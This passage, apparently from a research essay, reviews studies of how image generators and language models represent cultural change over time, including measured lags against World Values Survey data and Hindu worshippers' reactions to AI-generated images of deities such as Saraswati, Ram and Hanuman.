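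Saraswati's older and newer conventions differ in medium as well as dress, so naming a medium in a prompt can imply a period. "A stone carving of Saraswati" would probably make a bare torso more likely, and "a calendar print of Saraswati" a sari, though neither prompt gives a date. Adding "in the 21st century" to get the current convention might also change the medium, producing something like a photograph of a woman in costume instead of the kind of picture that people now hang in a household shrine.

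De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also looked for anachronisms. For each prompt, a language model listed objects that would be out of place, such as headphones in the eighteenth century. Three vision-language models then checked the pictures for these objects, and the researchers took the majority answer. An object's frequency was how often it appeared among all the pictures for a period, and its severity was how often it appeared when the language model had proposed it. Headphones and similar devices were fairly rare overall but had high severity, appearing in nearly all the pictures for which the language model had proposed them.

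Stable Diffusion 3 produced the most anachronisms of the models tested. An automatic method flagged them in 20% of its pictures set in the nineteenth century and 25% of those set in the 1930s. These rates are rough, because the method agreed with the majority of human reviewers 75% of the time on a sample of the pictures. Clothing was the most frequent anachronism across the models, though its severity was low.

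These mistakes are the opposite of lag, but they suggest that the models don't fully separate periods and that an activity's modern associations can override a date.

The study's demographic measure is less useful. A face classifier estimated the gender and race of the people in each picture, and the researchers compared the results with GPT-4o's estimates of what was plausible for that activity and period. By this standard, FLUX.1 showed too many men, even in pictures of cooking, and all three models generally showed too many white people, except in pictures of religion and farming, where non-white faces increased sharply. But the researchers could check GPT-4o's estimates against historical statistics only for education, agriculture and work, and even then they had to use continent instead of race. Much of this measure therefore compares one model's pictures with another model's unverified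 estimates. The same approach would be particularly risky for Saraswati's dress, because a language model's estimate of what is usual might draw on the same mixture of old and new sources as the pictures.

Every prompt in the study states a period, so its results can't reveal what these models draw when the period is missing.

### Old styles and their revivals

Architecture is a closer parallel to Ravi Varma's prints, because nineteenth-century architects also reworked medieval forms. In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) tested Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Microsoft Image Generator and Midjourney on 30 architectural styles and ornaments. They requested four pictures for each prompt from each generator, and two architectural historians judged whether each picture was accurate. On average, 42% were judged accurate, ranging from 32% for Microsoft's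 generator to 52% for Imagen 3.

The researchers noticed that the generators tended to confuse medieval styles with their later revivals. When they asked for a Gothic Revival building, for example, one picture looked more like the Flamboyant Gothic of the late fifteenth century, with large windows and abundant stone tracery. They did not count how often this happened. Prompts for Neo-Classicism and Egyptian Revival, which also rework older styles, produced some of the more accurate images in their groups, so generators can sometimes handle a revival quite well.

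Ravi Varma's print of Saraswati keeps the four arms, book and vina of earlier temple sculpture, much as a Gothic Revival church keeps the medieval pointed arch. An image generator that has learned what the old and new versions share, but not how they differ, could easily mix them. A vision-language model that grades pictures could also confuse the two versions if it checked for a vina but ignored the clothes. Still, the two Saraswatis may be easier to tell apart than a medieval church and a Gothic Revival one, because Ravi Varma was not trying to revive medieval sculpture and replaced the goddess's body, dress and surroundings.

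The Gothic example looks like lag, because the generator produced an older style than the prompt named. But a tendency to add ornament could also account for the extra tracery, and it explains the errors with capitals, the carved tops of columns, better than a preference for older forms does. Only 5% of the pictures of Doric and Ionic capitals were accurate, compared with 95% of the Corinthian ones. About 60% of the Doric and Ionic pictures looked Corinthian instead, although Doric is both plainer and older. A tendency to add ornament might favour a carved goddess covered in jewellery, but a generator could just as easily add more jewellery to a goddess in a sari.

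Magrill and colleagues also found that the four pictures for a prompt often succeeded or failed together. All four were accurate in 31% of the sets, and none were in 42%. The researchers suggest that a generator defaults to a familiar prototype when a prompt names something uncommon, but they did not examine any training data. If the same is true of deities, a user who gets the wrong convention once can't expect to fix it by trying again, though the researchers warn against extending their results to non-Western styles.

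Their scoring criteria also contain mistakes. They date Carolingian architecture to the early fourth century and associate it with Constantine, but it dates from the eighth and ninth centuries, under Charlemagne and his successors. The generators' poor results for that style may partly reflect this error. Anyone grading pictures of Saraswati would risk similar mistakes, because the history of her blouse is much less settled than the dating of Carolingian architecture.

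### Colonial pictures as an explanation

*From Prompt to Prejudice* (Varghese and Rani, 2025) is the only one of these studies to focus on India alone, and it includes religious imagery. Varghese and Rani compared Midjourney and ChatGPT on nine prompts about religion, contemporary social life and power. They interpreted the pictures using visual social semiotics, which studies how the elements of an image convey social meaning.

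The researchers report that Midjourney and ChatGPT both reproduced colonial-era ways of representing India, even when the prompts were culturally sensitive. In one pattern, which they call "temporal displacement", the images show modern life but keep it within orientalist categories, meaning Western clichés about the East. The images also favoured formal institutions over community-based authority and turned cultural practices into attractive pictures for a global market. Midjourney did this more through artistic stylisation, while ChatGPT tended to reduce the culture to a fixed essence.

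An image of a snake charmer with a smartphone would fit the pattern of temporal displacement, but it would be a stereotype rather than a case of lag.

Varghese and Rani attribute the patterns to training data that reflect "centuries of colonial visual documentation" rather than to explicit programming choices. Nine prompts and the researchers' own interpretation can't establish this. Somebody would have to examine the training data, or train similar models on different collections and compare their pictures. Prompt revision could produce some of the same effects, since Urman and colleagues found that it added clichés to pictures of India without any change to the image model. A close reading can still identify meanings that a classifier would miss, though readers with other backgrounds might interpret the same pictures differently. Nine prompts are enough to find a pattern worth testing but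 too few to estimate how common it is.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't predict which convention a model would follow when drawing Saraswati. Colonial-era pictures include both photographs of temple sculptures and the Ravi Varma Press's prints, so a model trained on them could learn either one.

Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, in *‘We can see a savage’*, used far more material to study what they call the colonial gaze. They collected more than 3,800 captions that Midjourney produced for 100 archival pictures of "human zoos", in which Europeans and Americans displayed colonised people between the 1870s and the 1930s. This is better evidence that a commercial product can attach colonial ideas to an image. But the researchers supplied the colonial images, so the captions can't show whether Midjourney draws on such images when someone asks for a goddess.

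### What nobody has tested

No published test appears to compare sculptural and print conventions in generated pictures of Hindu deities. Some benchmarks include a deity, Indian objects or religious scenes, but they measure other things.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully generators follow detailed prompts, includes a request for an eight-armed Vishnu on a throne under a sacred peepal tree. AI judges answer 33 yes-or-no questions about the picture, such as whether it shows Vishnu, a throne and weapons. A Vishnu with a medieval body and one from a modern calendar could both pass these checks. Another question is whether the picture is photorealistic, which would favour the prints' naturalism, but none of the questions quoted in the paper is about which period's convention the generator followed.

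*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) covers Indian objects such as boats and drums. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 3 for a Chundan Vallam, a type of racing boat, it produced South Asian homes, people and food, which reflects missing knowledge rather than reliance on outdated norms. To get better pictures, they gave the model prompts that DALL-E had rewritten. One described the "nostalgia and serenity" of a picture of an "ancient Indian board game". Such words could make a picture look older, so a test that used rewritten prompts would measure the effects of both the rewriting and the image model.

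The closest large test of generated religious art concerns Christianity. *Seeing The Words* (2025) generated more than 7,000 images from biblical passages and chose five paintings as references for each prompt. Neural networks then assessed the images, including their sentiment. Comparing generated images with earlier art is a step toward measuring lag, but researchers would also need references from different periods to tell which period the output resembles most.

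Nobody has published how often current image generators draw Saraswati in a sari when the prompt contains only her name, or whether that rate changes when the prompt is in Hindi or Bengali. There is also no count of how often the pictures that worshippers now buy and share show her in a sari rather than in the dress of the older carvings. Without that count, a strong tendency to draw her like the carved goddesses would suggest that generators lag behind current practice, but couldn't show by how much. Generators may already draw her in a sari nearly every time, in which case there would be no lag in her dress.

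## Surveys repeated over decades: how many years language models lag

Researchers have a dated series of surveys of people's values, but no such series of devotional pictures to compare with an image generator's output. Since 1981, interviewers for the World Values Survey, an international research programme, have asked people in the same countries many of the same questions about every five years. The programme's file of repeated questions combines 306 surveys from 108 countries and territories, according to its *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024).

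When surveys repeat a question over decades, researchers can measure a language model's lag in years. Suppose 70% of a country's adults said in 2000 that divorce is never justified, and 40% said so in 2020. If a model estimates 65% when the prompt names the country but no year, its answer is closer to the 2000 result, which puts it 20 years behind the newest survey.

Facts are harder to date than survey answers. *Set the Clock* (2024) tested language models on time-sensitive questions about the years 2020 to 2023 and found that their answers were scattered across time, but it also notes that it is hard to determine exactly when a piece of knowledge changed. A survey has known fieldwork dates, although attitudes may have shifted at any point between two surveys.

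### The implicit anchor

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, a September 2026 paper by Yalda Daryani, Miranda Bogen and Madeleine Daepp, uses the World Values Survey to date the answers of four language models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). It covers 40 countries with at least three surveys between about 1999 and 2023.

The paper uses ten survey questions, including how important God is in people's lives, whether abortion and homosexuality can be justified, whether most people can be trusted, and which qualities children should learn at home. Political scientists use these questions to place countries on a chart called the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, political participation and quality of life. On average,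 countries lie 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

Each prompt described a group of people and asked the model to estimate what share of them would choose each answer, rather than to answer the survey question itself. One version of the prompt named only "a population of adults", another named a country, and a third named a country and a year, as in "adults living in Argentina in 2017". Daryani and colleagues repeated every question ten times and averaged the estimates.

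The implicit anchor is the past date whose recorded data best match a model's answer to an undated prompt. The paper finds it as follows:

1. Use the real responses to place the country on the map once for each survey.
2. Ask the model about the country without naming a year, and place its answers on the same map.
3. Measure the distance from the model's point to each of the survey points.
4. Find the closest survey. Its year is the implicit anchor.
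5. Subtract the anchor from the year of the country's newest survey. The difference is the lag.

India's surveys took place in 2001, 2006, 2012 and 2023. If a model's answers about India come closest to those of 2012, the lag is 11 years. The only other possible lags are 0, 17 and 22 years, so a single country's lag is a crude measure and the average over many countries is more informative.

The averages below leave out Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, where values barely moved and the closest survey would mean little.

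| Model | Average lag in years (95% interval) | Median lag in years | Countries where the newest survey fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 (2.6–6.6) | 0 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 (2.6–7.0) | 0 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 (4.0–8.1) | 5.5 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 (4.9–9.3) | 6.0 | 36% |

Gemini's answers fit the newest survey best for 20 of the 36 countries and were about ten years behind on average for the other 16, so its overall average lag of 4.5 years doesn't describe a typical country. The models' intervals overlap a good deal, so their order is uncertain.

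### How much of the lag is a lean toward the past

This method can't produce a negative lag, because a model's answers can't be matched to a survey later than the newest one. Random errors therefore push the average lag above zero even if a model has no tendency to give old answers. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of about eight years and would select the newest survey about 30% of the time. Gemini and Qwen did clearly better than random selection. Claude's interval includes eight years, and GPT's just reaches it.

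When only the country was named, the models' points were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from the country's newest survey position. That is close enough to tell most countries apart, but the Netherlands, Brazil and Japan each moved less than 0.15 units per decade. For countries like these, an error of ordinary size can put a model's point nearer to an old survey and so cause a wrong match.

The direction of the errors is a better clue to whether a model lags. Nearly all the countries moved toward secular values and self-expression, so a lagging model should place them too traditional and too low on self-expression. Claude, GPT and Gemini did place countries slightly too traditional, by about 0.05 units. But Claude and GPT also placed them too high on self-expression, by 0.04 and 0.09 units, and Gemini had no bias on that axis. Qwen placed countries ahead of the trend on both axes, too secular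 and too high on self-expression, even though its measured lag was 4.7 years.

So the lags reliably describe which survey fits best, but they are weaker evidence that the models are biased toward older values, because some of the measured lag is probably just inaccuracy.

The gap between the models' answers and the present could also be longer than these figures, because the paper counts back from each country's last survey. Most of those surveys date from 2017 to 2020. India's is unusually recent, and its 2023 data arrived in that survey wave's final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The next wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. For a country last surveyed in 2018, a model that matches the survey perfectly has a lag of zero in this paper, even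 though its answers are out of date if attitudes there have kept changing.

### Movement, reversals and the effect of naming a year

Daryani and colleagues also named the year of each survey in the prompt, to see whether the models' answers changed over time as the survey answers had. In ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, the survey answers had moved in a fairly steady direction. Claude's answers typically covered 45% of the distance between the first survey and the last, Gemini's 56%, GPT's 58% and Qwen's 68%. In the four countries where values had barely moved, all the models' answers moved more than the survey answers did, though four countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

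Almost every country moved in the same direction, so it is not very impressive that a model gets the direction right. To check whether the models also had the timing right, the researchers shuffled each model's steps, for example by comparing its step for 2005–2012 with what happened in 2012–2017. If a model's answers reflect when a country changed, they should fit worse after shuffling. Gemini's answers fit worse in every version of the test, Claude's and GPT's in some versions, and Qwen's in none.

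Naming the year did not reliably improve accuracy. For each country, the paper compared the undated answer with an answer for the year of the newest survey. On average, naming the year made Claude's answers 0.005 units worse and GPT's 0.009 units better, with Gemini and Qwen in between, and none of these changes was reliably different from zero. A recent year should move a model forward if its default answers are years behind, though it would help little if they are already up to date. These models did not move forward, so either they made little use of the year or much of their error had nothing to do with time.

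Six countries, including India, had reversed direction. The paper measures a reversal as an angle, where 0° means a country continued in a straight line and 180° means it went straight back. India turned by 169° at its 2012 survey. To count as reproducing a reversal, a model's answers had to turn by at least 120° at the same survey and cover at least half the real distance before and after the turn. Claude's answers for India turned by 162° but covered only 48% of the distance, so they narrowly failed. Gemini's turned by 67°, Qwen's by 43° and GPT's by 15°. Across the six countries and four models, only 4 of the 24 cases passed.

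Reversals also complicate the implicit anchor. If a country's survey answers shift and then shift back, they can end up close to those from years earlier. A model that represents the present almost correctly might then match an old survey slightly better than the latest one, and the method would record a long lag.

### Measuring change one question at a time

Combining ten questions into one point can hide changes that cancel out, so *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) examined questions separately. It took 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the similar International Social Survey Programme, and paired answers from an older and a newer year for the same question and country. This gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries, with data from 1985 to 2022. The study tested six models: Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, two versions of Qwen, and DeepSeek-V3. As in the other paper,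 each model estimated what percentage of people would choose each answer.

To measure how far opinion had shifted, they used the normalised Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. One of their examples is a question to people in Bangladesh about whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country:

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
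|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps between the running totals add up to 75.6 percentage points. Dividing by three, the number of steps on the scale, gives 25.2 points, or a distance of about 0.25. The distance ranges from 0, if the answers had not changed, to 1, if everybody had moved from one end of the scale to the other. A switch from "very bad" to "very good" adds three times as much as a switch from "very bad" to "fairly bad".

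"Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that compared only the most common answers would have missed this shift.

The magnitude ratio compares the change in a model's estimates with the real change:

magnitude ratio = distance between the model's estimates for the two years ÷ distance between the two real surveys

If a model's estimates for Bangladesh in 1996 and 2018 were 0.10 apart, the ratio would be 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, so the model would have shown 40% of the change. The ratio doesn't measure direction, so a model that wrongly showed Bangladeshis turning against army rule could also get 0.4. Saha and colleagues therefore measured direction separately.

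Where opinion had shifted by 0.20 or more, the median ratio ranged from 0.26 for GPT-5.4 to 0.40 for one of the Qwen models. These medians somewhat overstate how well the models did, because they leave out pairs where a model gave the same estimates for both years, which happened in 10% to 33% of cases. The models usually got the direction of the shift right. Ratios were higher for smaller shifts, partly because the same movement in a model's answers makes a larger ratio when the real shift is small.

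Even when real opinion was stable, 30% to 36% of the models' pairs of estimates differed noticeably. Both papers found that the models understated large changes and exaggerated small ones.

### Which year an undated answer matches

Saha and colleagues also asked the models every question without specifying a year and looked for the survey closest to each answer. They excluded the quarter of question-and-country combinations where a model's undated answer was furthest from every survey, so that a lack of knowledge would not count as a mismatch in time. Among the rest, the newest survey was the best match in only 46% to 48% of cases, the oldest in 37% to 38%, and one from the years between in the remainder.

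More than half of the answers fit an older survey, mostly because there are so many older surveys to match. For Llama, the paper compares the results with random choice. When there were only two surveys, Llama's answer matched the newer one 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. With three or more, it matched the newest 36% of the time, against 31% by chance. It also matched the oldest survey slightly less often than chance would predict. Llama's undated answers therefore lean slightly toward the present, but they are only loosely tied to any date.

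Naming a year made little difference on average here too. But on questions where opinion had shifted by 0.20 or more, naming the older year brought all six models 0.03 to 0.05 closer to the older survey, while naming the newer year had almost no effect. Daryani and colleagues tested dates only with the newest year, so the two papers agree. With these models, giving the date may slightly improve answers about the past but does almost nothing for answers about the present.

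### Weaker results outside the West

When opinion was stable, the models did about equally well in several parts of the world. Saha and colleagues counted a pair as accurate if the estimates for both years were within 0.10 of the real answers. On World Values Survey questions, the models were accurate on 71% of stable pairs in Western countries, 72% in the Middle East and North Africa, and 73% in sub-Saharan Africa.

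Where opinion had moved by 0.10 or more, the models' accuracy was 35% in Western countries, 29% in Latin America and 21% in East Asia. It was 16% both in South and Southeast Asia and in the Middle East and North Africa. Shifts in South and Southeast Asia were only slightly larger than those in the West, so their size explains little of the difference in accuracy. In these lowest-scoring regions, the models were roughly as accurate as elsewhere on stable attitudes but much less accurate on how attitudes had changed.

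The gap is far smaller in the other survey programme, with 30% accuracy for Western countries and 23% to 29% for the other regions with enough data. The programmes cover different questions and countries, so the size of the Western advantage depends a lot on both.

For large shifts in opinion, the models' accuracy also varied by subject. It was lowest for democracy, inequality and the economy, and highest for family life. Two of the paper's examples show Llama's errors about India. Its estimates of opinion on income equality hardly moved, although Indian opinion had shifted a great deal. Its estimates of the importance of religion moved in the opposite direction to people's survey answers. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate types of error, so the examples don't show how often Llama gets India wrong.

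### Why another study found the models up to date

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that language models are closest to contemporary opinion. They used 75 questions common to the last three waves of the World Values Survey, the earliest of which began in 2005. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched the newest wave best.

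The difference comes mainly from averaging. Liu and colleagues averaged over questions and countries, then asked which wave fitted best. Daryani and colleagues got the same result when they averaged. Gemini's mean distance was 0.155 from the newest survey, 0.186 from the one before and 0.226 from the one before that. The older matches appeared only when they looked for the best-fitting survey in each country separately.

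An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's answers differ from the newest survey by 0.10 in country A, 0.20 in country B and 0.22 in country C, and from an older survey by 0.40, 0.18 and 0.20. The older survey is closer in two of the three countries, but the newest is closer on average (0.17 against 0.26) because the older one fits so badly in country A.

The choice of countries may also have favored the newest wave. Liu and colleagues kept a country only if a model's answers matched its newest survey about as well as the worldwide average answer did. A country could pass this test partly because the model happened to fit that survey, and the model would then be likely to fit the country's older surveys less well. Liu and colleagues also appear to have asked the models how people in general would answer, whereas the prompts in the two later papers named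 each country.

They suggest two reasons why models might favour the present. Developers train models on feedback from people with current views, and the web holds more material from recent years than from earlier ones. They tested neither explanation, but both are plausible and would apply to image generators to some extent, since people also rate pictures and upload more of them every year.

### From survey answers to pictures

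These results are the best evidence that AI models represent social change poorly, but they concern text, and for several reasons they do not extend to pictures of Saraswati.

The most important difference is the time scale. The oldest survey in any of the three studies dates from 1985, when Ravi Varma's design had already been in print for about ninety years. An image model seven years behind on Saraswati's dress would still draw a sari. Even Karan Acharya's frowning Hanuman, from 2015, would be missing only if the lag were more than ten years. A model would have to be more than a century behind to draw Saraswati as she appears in temple sculpture, and nothing in the surveys suggests a lag that long. If image models do draw her that way, the likelier cause is the large number of well-captioned photographs of medieval sculpture, which has no obvious counterpart in the survey studies.

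The surveys also describe whole countries. An average for India includes Muslims, Christians and Sikhs as well as Hindus who disagree with one another, and none of the questions is about how a goddess should look. Saha and colleagues note that their benchmark covers attitudes and values but not everyday customs or material culture, which includes devotional prints. People can change their minds about divorce or democracy without changing the prints they hang at home.

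A survey result is also a percentage, so a model can give a figure between the old value and the new one. A single picture has to show one particular form of dress, so proportions can only be measured across a large set of pictures. Applying the implicit anchor to images would therefore require many generated pictures, and a dated collection of real ones in place of the surveys.

A language model's lag could still affect images directly if the model rewrites prompts for an image generator and its information about what Indians wear or worship is outdated. None of the three survey studies tested this, and a model's estimate of how many Indians think God is important is weak evidence of which clothes it would add to a prompt about Saraswati.

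## What worshippers and other communities say about generated images

Unlike the values surveys, the interviews by Das and colleagues dealt directly with religious images. The researchers asked Hindus in Bangladesh about AI-generated pictures, videos and answers. The study ran from June 2024 to April 2026 and consisted of 15 Zoom interviews, in Bengali or English, averaging 40 minutes.

The researchers recruited practising Hindus with some experience of generative AI through their own social networks, Facebook groups about Hinduism, in-person approaches and referrals. The ten men and five women who took part were between 25 and 63 and differed in caste, education and knowledge of scripture. People who join a Facebook group about Hinduism probably care more than most about how the gods look, so these participants may be stricter than average. The researchers say they did not intend the findings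 to generalise.

The interview questions covered deities, holy books and rituals, and what participants thought of AI versions of them. Participants shared examples where possible. They discussed whatever they had come across, and the paper doesn't give the generator or prompt behind the pictures of deities. The interviews are therefore hard to use as evidence of a model's defaults, since someone who posts a furious Hanuman, for example, may have asked for one.

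### Complaints about pictures

A 29-year-old man said that a picture of Ram with very white skin had bothered him. He said that the *Ramayana* describes the god as dark and serene, like a field of grass, and that a pale, almost European-looking Ram imposes another standard of beauty on the tradition. He feared that people who rarely read scripture would come to accept such pictures as authentic.

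The same man complained that AI often shows Hanuman as aggressive, "almost always angry, or in a fighting stance". In the *Ramayana* Hanuman is also wise, devoted and compassionate, and the man had grown up imagining him that way. He added that AI leaves out less popular readings, such as the idea that Hanuman stood for a tribe whose members wore monkey-like symbols. The paper presents the complaints about Ram and Hanuman as if several people shared them, but it quotes only this man on them and doesn't say how many people made them.

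Sexualised and exoticised images of goddesses troubled participants most. Hindus often address a goddess as mother, which helps explain why they felt so strongly. Participants compared these images unfavourably with traditional paintings and feared that the religious majority would ridicule Hindus because of them. One man disliked modernised images of deities more generally. He accepted that others might enjoy them, but felt that too much modernisation weakened the forms that made worship meaningful to him.

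Another participant objected that AI-generated pictures of Tantra, a group of Hindu ritual traditions with its own philosophy and disciplines, present it as black magic. The participant said they looked "almost satanic or hypersexual", with dark colours, skulls, fire and exoticised women. Removing the skulls and severed heads would not be a good remedy, because they belong to the imagery of some fierce goddesses, including Kali.

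A 33-year-old man asked an AI system to draw people of different castes, and it showed him a man in a *pagri*, a kind of turban. He said he had never seen a Brahmin in Bangladesh wear one. This is the study's only complaint about a still picture in which the participant clearly wrote the prompt himself, so it is the study's best evidence of a detail coming from the model rather than the prompt, though it rests on one man's memory of one request.

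A more accurate picture would not have satisfied everyone. A 35-year-old man said that AI keeps showing gods in human form and overlooks the formless ultimate reality that the deities express. Remarks like his led Das and colleagues to propose "interpretive alignment", in which a system makes clear which tradition it draws on.

Participants also objected to videos in which deities speak, an objection that would apply even if the deities looked exactly as tradition requires. A 31-year-old man had seen Krishna give advice about teenage love that appears nowhere in the *Bhagavad Gita*, the scripture in which Krishna counsels the warrior Arjuna. He and his friends used to laugh at invented quotations, which they called "Instagram Gita", but now that Krishna seems to say the words himself, laughing feels like mocking the god. A 27-year-old man described Facebook videos in which Lakshmi threatens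 viewers with years of bad luck if they don't share the post. He noted that printed leaflets used to carry similar threats, but he found them more convincing from a talking goddess and thought they made her look petty.

### What participants valued

The 29-year-old who disliked the pale Ram also gave the clearest account of how generated images can help. He said that a worshipper needs a clear mental picture of a chosen deity to meditate. Scripture gives a general description, and devotees fill in the rest according to their emotions and state of mind. Most people can't paint or make idols, so he welcomed tools that had let people create detailed, serene images closer to what they imagined.

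He therefore wanted devotees to be free to decide much of a deity's appearance, but he didn't think they could decide that Ram is pale. A single default image would suit this kind of meditation poorly even if all its conventions were current, because two worshippers of the same god may want different pictures.

A 48-year-old woman found stories from scripture easier to remember when she watched a channel that illustrates them with AI-generated visuals. Others used AI for text. A 52-year-old woman who had never studied scripture in depth asked AI for verses that fitted problems at work or in her family. A 31-year-old man said that caste norms forbid him, as a non-Brahmin, to touch certain scriptures, so he used AI as "a loophole" to learn what they contain, though he wasn't sure the answers were accurate. Cheap prints had earlier offered a similar workaround to people whom priests kept out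 of temples.

### Which expectation did the picture break?

The participants compared the pictures with scripture, the images they grew up with, the customs of their region and their sense of what is decent now. Sorted by these standards, few of the complaints concern an outdated convention.

| Complaint | What the picture departed from | Was it older or newer than what people wanted? |
|---|---|---|
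| Pale Ram | Scripture | Newer than the text, though fair-skinned gods predate AI |
| Angry Hanuman | Childhood imagery, and also scripture | Newer |
| Modernised deities | Familiar devotional imagery | Newer |
| Sexualised goddesses | Present decency | Unclear, but people preferred traditional paintings |
| Tantra as black magic | Present decency, and the tradition's own teaching | Neither: an outsider's stereotype |
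| Brahmin in a turban | Regional custom | Neither: probably a custom from elsewhere |

The source of Ram's pale skin in generated images is hard to date. If Pattanaik is right that Ravi Varma made the gods look like fair-skinned Brahmins, a generator could have learned Ram's complexion from prints more than a century old. It could also have learned to draw people in general with light skin. The models De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested drew more non-white faces in religious scenes, which is slight evidence against this second explanation, but those models were older and the prompts didn't name a god.

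A standard based on childhood imagery changes with each generation. Karan Acharya's frowning Hanuman appeared in 2015, when the man who complained was about twenty. A child born that year could grow up with the angry version and find a gentle Hanuman strange. A developer who tried to match worshippers' memories would have to decide whose to use.

Regional customs vary more by place than by date. The turban would reflect an abandoned norm only if Brahmins in Bangladesh had once generally worn one, and nothing in the study suggests they did. Das and colleagues think the model used a North Indian template. If so, training it on newer pictures from North India would reinforce the mistake.

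### Pictures that are too new

The pictures of Hanuman that interviewees complained about follow a recently popular version rather than the older convention, in which he sits at Ram's feet. This is evidence against the idea that image models simply reproduce older conventions. Das and colleagues suggest that AI tends to produce whatever is visually striking, commercially familiar, politically popular or widely shared online. This is plausible, but they did not examine any training data.

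The angry Hanuman may also be current only in some places. Menon documented its spread in four Indian cities, but a picture that looks normal on a rickshaw in Delhi may never have become the norm among Hindus in Bangladesh. In that case the model would favour one living community over another.

None of the people quoted complained that a deity looked too much like an ancient carving. This is only weak evidence that generators avoid the older convention. Worshippers may have seen such pictures and not minded them, since many Hindus revere medieval statues. Or they may have seen few, because people who make images for Facebook prefer something more dramatic.

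### Where a sexualised goddess comes from

Das and colleagues don't describe what the goddesses in the sexualised images wore or how they posed. Participants could have been objecting to a bare torso, a tight blouse, a seductive expression or something else, so we can't tell whether the images drew on temple sculpture, where goddesses are lightly clothed.

A generator could have learned any of these from fantasy art or sexualised pictures of women on the web, without having seen a temple carving. The user may also have requested a sexualised image. The participants' contrast with traditional paintings doesn't show whether temple sculpture was the source, because both a carved goddess and a fantasy heroine would look different from a devotional print.

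Details in the pictures would help identify their source. A goddess with a sacred thread, a jewelled hip-belt and a noose in one hand would suggest sculpture, while one with none of these, posed like a fashion model, would suggest a different source. Even if the resemblance were close, researchers would have to confirm the source from the training data or by experiment.

### Turning judgements into ratings

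Interviews with 15 people about pictures they recall can show what they mind and why, but not how often a generator makes a particular mistake. In four other studies, members of specific communities judged sets of generated images. None reports separate results for Hindu deities, but they show how much people from the same community agree.

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) involved 59 people from 19 countries. The team planned a checklist of cultural elements for testing any image generator. In workshops with 34 participants, experts in cultural studies warned against a universal test, so the team had small groups judge pictures of their own countries instead. The groups came from Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Each had a member of the research team and, on average, two other people.

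The team used Gemini to make 312 images, three for each of 13 prompts per country, on subjects such as birthdays, breakfasts and families. The researchers wrote down what they expected before generating anything, which was useful because a picture can influence what people think they wanted. The groups found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and considered about half of those demeaning.

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Averaged over seven questions, alpha was 0.53 for the Pakistani group and 0.42 for the Irish group, but 0.01 for the South Koreans and −0.06 for the Nigerians. The Pakistani and Irish groups consisted of women of similar ages, so their higher agreement may reflect that similarity more than any national consensus.

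Some of the disagreements followed social differences. In the Nigerian group, a woman who still lived in Nigeria found one picture of a Nigerian demeaning and unsatisfactory, while two men did not. The only German-speaking Swiss participant gave low marks to images that presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, but the French speakers did not notice the error. Averaging the Swiss scores would have hidden a mistake that only one person knew enough to recognise. In groups this small, though, one unusual participant can also greatly change the result.

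*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study. It used 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and significant dates in ten countries, including India. Language models drafted the prompts from an educational guide to different cultures, and the researchers kept those that at least two of three people from the country recognised as realistic. Four image generators produced 3,637 images, and three people from the relevant country rated each one, giving 10,911 ratings.

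Raters gave an image 1 if it fully matched the prompt and its cultural context, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Of these ratings, 44% were below 1. The paper reasonably describes these as missed expectations, though many were partial matches. In half of these cases, raters faulted the image on something stated in the prompt, in 31% on something unstated, and in 18% on both. For a Hindu wedding, the unstated elements could include the priest and the sacred fire.

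Agreement was modest here too, with an alpha of 0.32 for the match with the prompt and 0.36 for the overall score. Raters sometimes gave an image different scores even when they noticed the same problem. Two Chinese raters both noticed that a bowl did not contain the special porridge of the Laba festival, but one gave the image 0 and the other gave it 0.5. In other cases, raters noticed different things. For a picture of Sikh children in an Indian classroom, one rater said the children looked foreign and another said that Sikh girls don't wear turbans.

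Indian raters aged 45 and over gave the images an average score of 0.67 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.78 from those aged 25 to 44 and 0.74 from those aged 18 to 24. This could reflect a change in expectations between generations, but older people may simply be stricter. There were only 32 Indian raters. Scores also differed by gender, with Indian men giving 0.80 and Indian women 0.73.

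The researchers made only one image per prompt with each generator, so they checked whether the faults would recur. They looked at four images for each of 20 prompts from India, Poland and China that had produced a faulty image. For every prompt, at least three of the four images had the fault. For example, all four pictures of visitors removing their shoes before entering a Hindu temple showed people with their shoes on. These mistakes were therefore consistent. A lag behind a community's current norms would also have to be consistent, but wearing shoes into a temple is an error rather than an old custom.

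### When the group leaves out what it disputes

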